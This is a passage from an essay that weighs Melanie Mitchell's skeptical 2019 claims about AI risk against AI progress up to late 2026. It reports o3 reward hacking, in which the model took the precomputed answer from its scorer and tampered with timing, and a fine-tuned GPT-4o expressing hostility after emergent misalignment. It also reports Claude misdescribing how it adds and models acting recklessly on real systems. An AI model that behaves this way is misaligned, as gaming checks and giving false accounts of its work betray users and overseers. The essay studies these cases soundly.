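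Mitchell's remark about desires is hard to reconcile with her 2019 op-ed, where she described desires and a sense of autonomy as bound up with general intelligence. If they are, a machine without desires is safe only until it becomes generally intelligent. After that, its safety depends on whether it has also acquired good values.

The debate changed few votes. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a forum post about the debate, gives the opening vote as 67 percent for the motion and 33 percent against. Munk Debates (2023) reported that 3 percent had changed their opinions by the end, while the blog Global Nerdy put the gain for Mitchell's side at 4 percent. Her side won because it gained votes, though a large majority still opposed it. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that the voting had failed at the end and that some people may never have sent their votes by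 email, so such a small shift may not reflect a real change in opinion.

### Whether concern comes with understanding

None of the critics had shown that building general intelligence would be likely to produce the second climate machine. Russell arrived at it by assuming a fixed goal, and the LessWrong reviewer by a thought experiment. Ngo gave a real example, but it was a kind of person rather than a machine, and an unusual kind. Most people who grow up among others come to understand them and to care about them at least a little.

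A point Mitchell made at the 2021 workshop may explain this. Millhouse and colleagues report that she said human learning depends on curiosity, on watching where others look, and on wanting to cooperate and imitate. She thought it too hasty to treat these as quirks of human design, since any general intelligence might need them to some degree. A baby learns what a word refers to partly by following an adult's gaze, which it would not do without some interest in what the adult is attending to. If a machine had to learn about people in the same way, some concern for them would be part of how it came to estimate H, so w would not be a separate number that happened to be zero.

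A comment on the LessWrong review suggests another version of the argument, one that doesn't depend on the machine having a childhood. Machines learn from data that people produce, so it may be very hard to make one that pursues only paper clips and has picked up no human values. A medical textbook, for instance, is written on the assumption that the patient should live.

But the same culture contains much cruelty and fraud, and a machine could learn to predict a kind person and a swindler equally well without becoming like either. Children are also born with instincts that evolved for life in groups, as Mitchell stresses. If their concern for others depends heavily on those instincts, culture alone may not produce it in a machine that lacks them.

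A little concern might not be enough, either. Tegmark told The Hub that people have usually driven other species extinct as a by-product of something else, such as cutting down a rainforest for money. Many of those people would have preferred the animals to survive, but not enough to leave the trees standing.

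## How the op-ed's claims have fared, 2023 to 2026

In 2019 Mitchell and Russell were arguing about machines that did not exist. Today's language models can discuss almost any subject, write software and work on long tasks with little help. They don't meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, so they can't show what a superintelligence would do. But Mitchell also made claims about when general AI would arrive and how common sense, values and arithmetic fit together in a thinking machine, and researchers can now compare those claims with real systems.

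### Many decades, if not centuries

By the autumn of 2026, seven years after Mitchell wrote that general AI would take "many decades, if not centuries," AI systems were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. OpenAI's models took 88 hours to solve the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and gases. Gautam Mukunda's column *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) noted that only three years earlier, OpenAI had been saying that its models were good at grade-school math. In October 2026, according to Digital Journal's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), models from OpenAI and Anthropic each disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size, whatever the method.

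In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* (2026) that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

Mathematics suits these systems because they have been trained on a great deal of it and a computer can check the result. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, measures how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks. The player enters a small game without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, according to Mowshowitz's reviews,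 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent.

These scores bear on an example Mitchell gave the mathematician Steven Strogatz about five years before the 2026 Quanta Magazine interview. She described a program that played an Atari game brilliantly but had to relearn it if someone moved the paddle by a few pixels, and said machines didn't seem able to transfer their brilliance to other domains. When Strogatz asked her in the 2026 interview whether this was still true, Mitchell answered that she didn't know how to talk about transfer when a model has been "trained on everything". ARC-AGI-3 avoids part of that difficulty because its games are new, although developers had eight months when they could have trained models on similar ones.

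People still disagree about whether such systems have general intelligence, mainly because their abilities are so uneven. Researchers quoted by Metz (2026), in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, describe AI as far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. Mitchell gives an example in *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review. In a word problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, because the small ones still count. Researchers at Apple found that adding irrelevant details like this made every model they tested do substantially worse. Those models were much weaker than the ones of late 2026, so the study is better evidence of how uneven AI can be than of which mistakes it still makes.

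The unevenness also makes it hard to say what would count as general intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define it as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, and argue that reducing it to a single number is always arbitrary. Suppose an AI scores 95 for mathematics and 30 for running a household, while a person scores 40 and 80. If both skills count equally, the AI is ahead by 62.5 to 60. If running a household counts double, the person is ahead by about 67 to 52. On this view, neither a silly mistake about kiwis nor a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would show whether a system has general intelligence.

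Mitchell's forecast now looks much too long, though it has not strictly failed, because no agreed event would mark the arrival of general AI. Her mistake was probably to assume that progress would depend on understanding biological intelligence. She told an interviewer that she had doubted predictions of rapid progress partly because knowledge of how biological intelligence works was not growing exponentially. Engineers turned out not to need that knowledge. They trained large neural networks on enormous amounts of text and, as Mitchell told Quanta, learning from data succeeded where attempts to program human psychology into machines had not.

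### Common sense without a body

In 2019, the year of the op-ed, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues published *WinoGrande*, a test of common sense with about 44,000 questions. They modelled it on an older kind of puzzle. If a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, what is too big? Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, although the grammar stays the same. People answered 94 percent of the WinoGrande questions correctly. The best programs of 2019 scored between 59 and 79 percent, and guessing would score 50. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 87.5 percent.

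Such scores can mislead, because a model may have seen some of the questions in training. Mitchell points out in The Yale Review that GPT-4 did very well on programming problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. But everyday use also suggests that the models have a good deal of common sense. For example, when asked whether killing everyone would be a good way to lower carbon dioxide, a current chatbot will explain why it would not.

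This fits Mitchell's view that ability and common sense come together. AI acquired common sense as it became much more general than a chess program, so AI research now seems unlikely to produce a climate machine that doesn't realize people don't want to die. As she expected, the models got their common sense from human culture, though they got it by processing what people had written rather than by growing up among them.

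The models' progress counts against the argument from embodied cognition that Mitchell added in 2021, since they have no bodies. She discussed this with the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan at a public event in March 2025, and they published the conversation as *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*. Narayanan did not share her intuition that a body matters so much. Mitchell replied that she had only an intuition, not proof, and that she was herself surprised by how much models could learn from language alone. She still expected a body to make learning more efficient, and noted that ChatGPT had reportedly trained on 5,000 times as many words as a ten-year-old has encountered. Like the commenter on LessWrong, Narayanan suggested that a learner might need to be active rather than to have a body, and Mitchell thought this was a good distinction. A year later, in Riley (2026), *Reflections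 on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, she called herself "agnostic" on whether intelligence requires a body.

The claim about efficiency is much weaker than a claim that machines need bodies. A machine that needs 5,000 childhoods' worth of words is expensive to train, but the expense doesn't make the finished machine less capable, and engineers can copy it as often as they like.

The models also had odd gaps in common sense. Narayanan liked to play rock-paper-scissors with new chatbots, letting the chatbot go first and then picking whatever beat its choice. When he asked how he kept winning, a typical chatbot would answer that he was good at reading robot minds. Almost none pointed out that he had chosen second, after seeing the chatbot's move. Mitchell's example was that ChatGPT could not draw a room without an elephant. The program that wrote ChatGPT's text could not see what a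 separate program had drawn, so it told her that the picture contained no elephant. Narayanan said that Google and OpenAI had released models in the previous week or so that seemed not to have this problem.

### Whether common sense brings restraint

Mitchell also claimed that common sense and values would temper how a machine pursues its objectives. Some of the best evidence on this concerns reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described several cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation. Instead, it looked inside the running scoring program, found the correct answer the scorer had already computed, and returned that. It also interfered with the timing of its own program.

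o3 cheated in about 30 percent of its runs on a set of AI research tasks, but in under 1 percent on a larger and more varied set. METR thought the difference might arise because the model could read the full scoring code in the research tasks. After one case of cheating, METR asked o3 ten times whether its approach had followed the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. Telling it in advance not to cheat made little difference.

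This is a small, real example of what Russell described, a machine that can identify what people want but does something else. The likely cause is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing a test even if it cheats.

But o3 gave its answers afterwards, and it may not have represented the conflict as clearly while it was working. Faking a speed test is also much less serious than killing someone, and a model might give people's wishes more weight when more is at stake. Still, Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of several cybersecurity incidents found that its models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that they were acting on real systems.

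Mitchell could reply that her claim doesn't apply to these models because they lack general intelligence. But the claim would then be much less reassuring, since it would not rule out a highly capable machine with plenty of common sense and no restraint.

*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, gives Mitchell more support. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with security holes without mentioning them. Then they asked it about unrelated matters, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20 percent of its answers were seriously harmful or hostile to people. These included statements that AI should enslave humans, as well as dangerous advice. The original model gave almost no such answers.

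The researchers also trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users wanted it for a computer security class. That model did not become hostile, so the change depended on the code looking like a betrayal of the user, not just on its being insecure.

This fits Mitchell's claim that the parts of a mind can't easily be separated. The researchers trained one narrow habit, and the way the model treated people in general changed too. If machines' traits are linked in this way, an engineer may not be able to remove a machine's concern for people and leave the rest of it humanlike.

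But the links between traits made the model's conduct worse, while the model remained competent. It still gave coherent answers and wrote code, though the code contained the kind of security holes it had learned to insert. So good values may tend to come together without being necessary for ability. The experiment also complicates Mitchell's claim that nobody will find it easy to insert objectives into an intelligent machine. A few thousand examples substantially changed the model's conduct, but not in a way the researchers had chosen. Most of its answers to the eight questions remained acceptable, so the training did not give the model a consistently bad character.

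### How a language model adds

Mitchell borrowed Hofstadter's 1979 suggestion that a thinking computer might be slow at adding because it would have no direct access to the circuits beneath its thoughts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds. They built a more readable approximation of the model and traced which of its internal features led to its answers to sums such as 36 + 59.

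The model used separate pathways to add the numbers. One estimated the answer at roughly 92. Another worked out the last digit, using what amounts to a memorized rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the rough estimate was enough to pick out 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its reply instead described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

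This supports Hofstadter's idea of a barrier, and in one respect the barrier is higher than he described. Someone adding up a grocery bill knows that they carried the one, but Claude was wrong even about the method it had used. Its account probably came from explanations that people had written.

The finding also makes some of Mitchell's later research harder to interpret. In *Do AI models perform human-like abstract reasoning across modalities?* (2025), Mitchell and several colleagues had models solve visual puzzles and state the rules behind their solutions. Some models matched people's accuracy when given the puzzles as text, but their stated rules relied on superficial features more often than people's did. A model that misdescribes how it adds could also misdescribe how it solved a puzzle, so its stated rules are imperfect evidence of how it reasons.

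The barrier matters little in practice because a language model can call a calculator or write a short program. Hofstadter had objected that a fallible thinker with a reliable calculator is still fallible. In July 2026 Mitchell raised a related doubt about AI mathematics. She recalled a 1970s program that combined mathematical ideas by the hundred and produced mostly junk, leaving a person to pick out the few interesting results. She didn't know how much of AI's recent success in mathematics worked similarly.

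The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that autumn largely resolves both worries, at least for proofs. Lean checks every step, so any mistakes Claude made along the way could not survive in the finished proof, though someone still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the right one. This works only where a computer can check the result, and no program can check whether a plan for the climate is wise.

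### Hofstadter and Mitchell since 2023

Hofstadter had been uneasy about AI since at least 2014, when, according to Mitchell's 2019 book, he told a group of engineers at a Google meeting that he was terrified. He feared that simple methods would reproduce what he most valued in people and so make it seem trivial. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he had guessed that only a program with general intelligence could beat even the best players at chess, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, though it could do little besides play chess.

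Even so, he had long thought that human-level AI would not come in his children's lifetime, until the language models changed his mind. In a 2023 podcast interview, Hofstadter said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He thought AI might soon eclipse humanity and become as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. His alarm doesn't show what machines will do, but Mitchell had relied on his picture of a thinking computer in the op-ed, and he no longer found that picture reassuring.

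Mitchell had heard his fears for years without sharing them. She recalls in the book that she had thought AI would not reach human level within a century, but the Google meeting made her ask whether she had underestimated it.

Her central idea has changed much less than his. In June 2025 she told the writer Jessica Nordell, in *How Your Cheese-Powered Baby Trounces AI*, that people are intelligent because of their "social embedding" and that one person alone is not very smart. Mitchell doesn't know how to fix a broken leg, but she knows how to find a doctor who does. She said arguments for existential risk rest on "a house of cards of assumptions", including the assumption that a machine could be superintelligent and yet stand outside society, protecting itself and gathering resources as subgoals. She also doubted that a machine could learn moral concepts without acting in the world, though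 she allowed that it might be possible. Her reason was that so much depends on context. A vaccination, for example, hurts a child but is for the child's good.

Language models are a difficult case for this view. People wrote most of their training data, and human workers rated their answers, so the models are in one sense products of society, yet o3 still cheated its users. Mitchell could fairly reply that learning from a culture's writings is not the same as living in it, with a reputation to lose and other people to answer to. But companies are already giving real work to models that have learned from those writings without living in the culture.

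In September 2025 Mitchell published *Magical Thinking on AI*, a reply to the Times columnist Thomas Friedman, who had warned of approaching superintelligence and called for the United States and China to cooperate on regulation. According to The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI*, she argued that training data can explain his examples, including chatbots that pursue hidden agendas. In March 2026 she similarly complained to Riley that people call AI systems devious and scheming, and that some politicians believe them and make policy accordingly. Such words can suggest motives that nobody has demonstrated, but behavior that training data explains can still be harmful. In the Betley experiment, for example, training data caused the change in the model's behavior, and a person who followed its dangerous advice would still get hurt.

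Mitchell has changed most on timelines. In The Yale Review she criticizes other people's forecasts, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 statement that hospitals should stop training radiologists. She argues that such predictions rely on benchmarks and isolated tasks, whereas most jobs require connecting tasks and adapting to the unexpected. This is a good argument against assuming that a high test score means a machine can do a job. But unlike in the op-ed, she doesn't counter short forecasts with a long one of her own, and she writes that it is unclear whether anyone is much closer to predicting AI's future accurately.

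In the same essay, she still rejects the idea that intelligence can be separated from bodies, emotions and caring. She takes the models' strange errors as evidence that any understanding they have is unlike ours. That makes her view easier to test than it was in 2019. If the errors keep disappearing while the models still have no bodies or feelings, she will have less evidence for it, and the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores already weakens her case somewhat. Some months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Quanta Magazine asked Mitchell what had surprised her most in recent years. "I never would've dreamed it," she said of how far AI had come just by training on human language and images.
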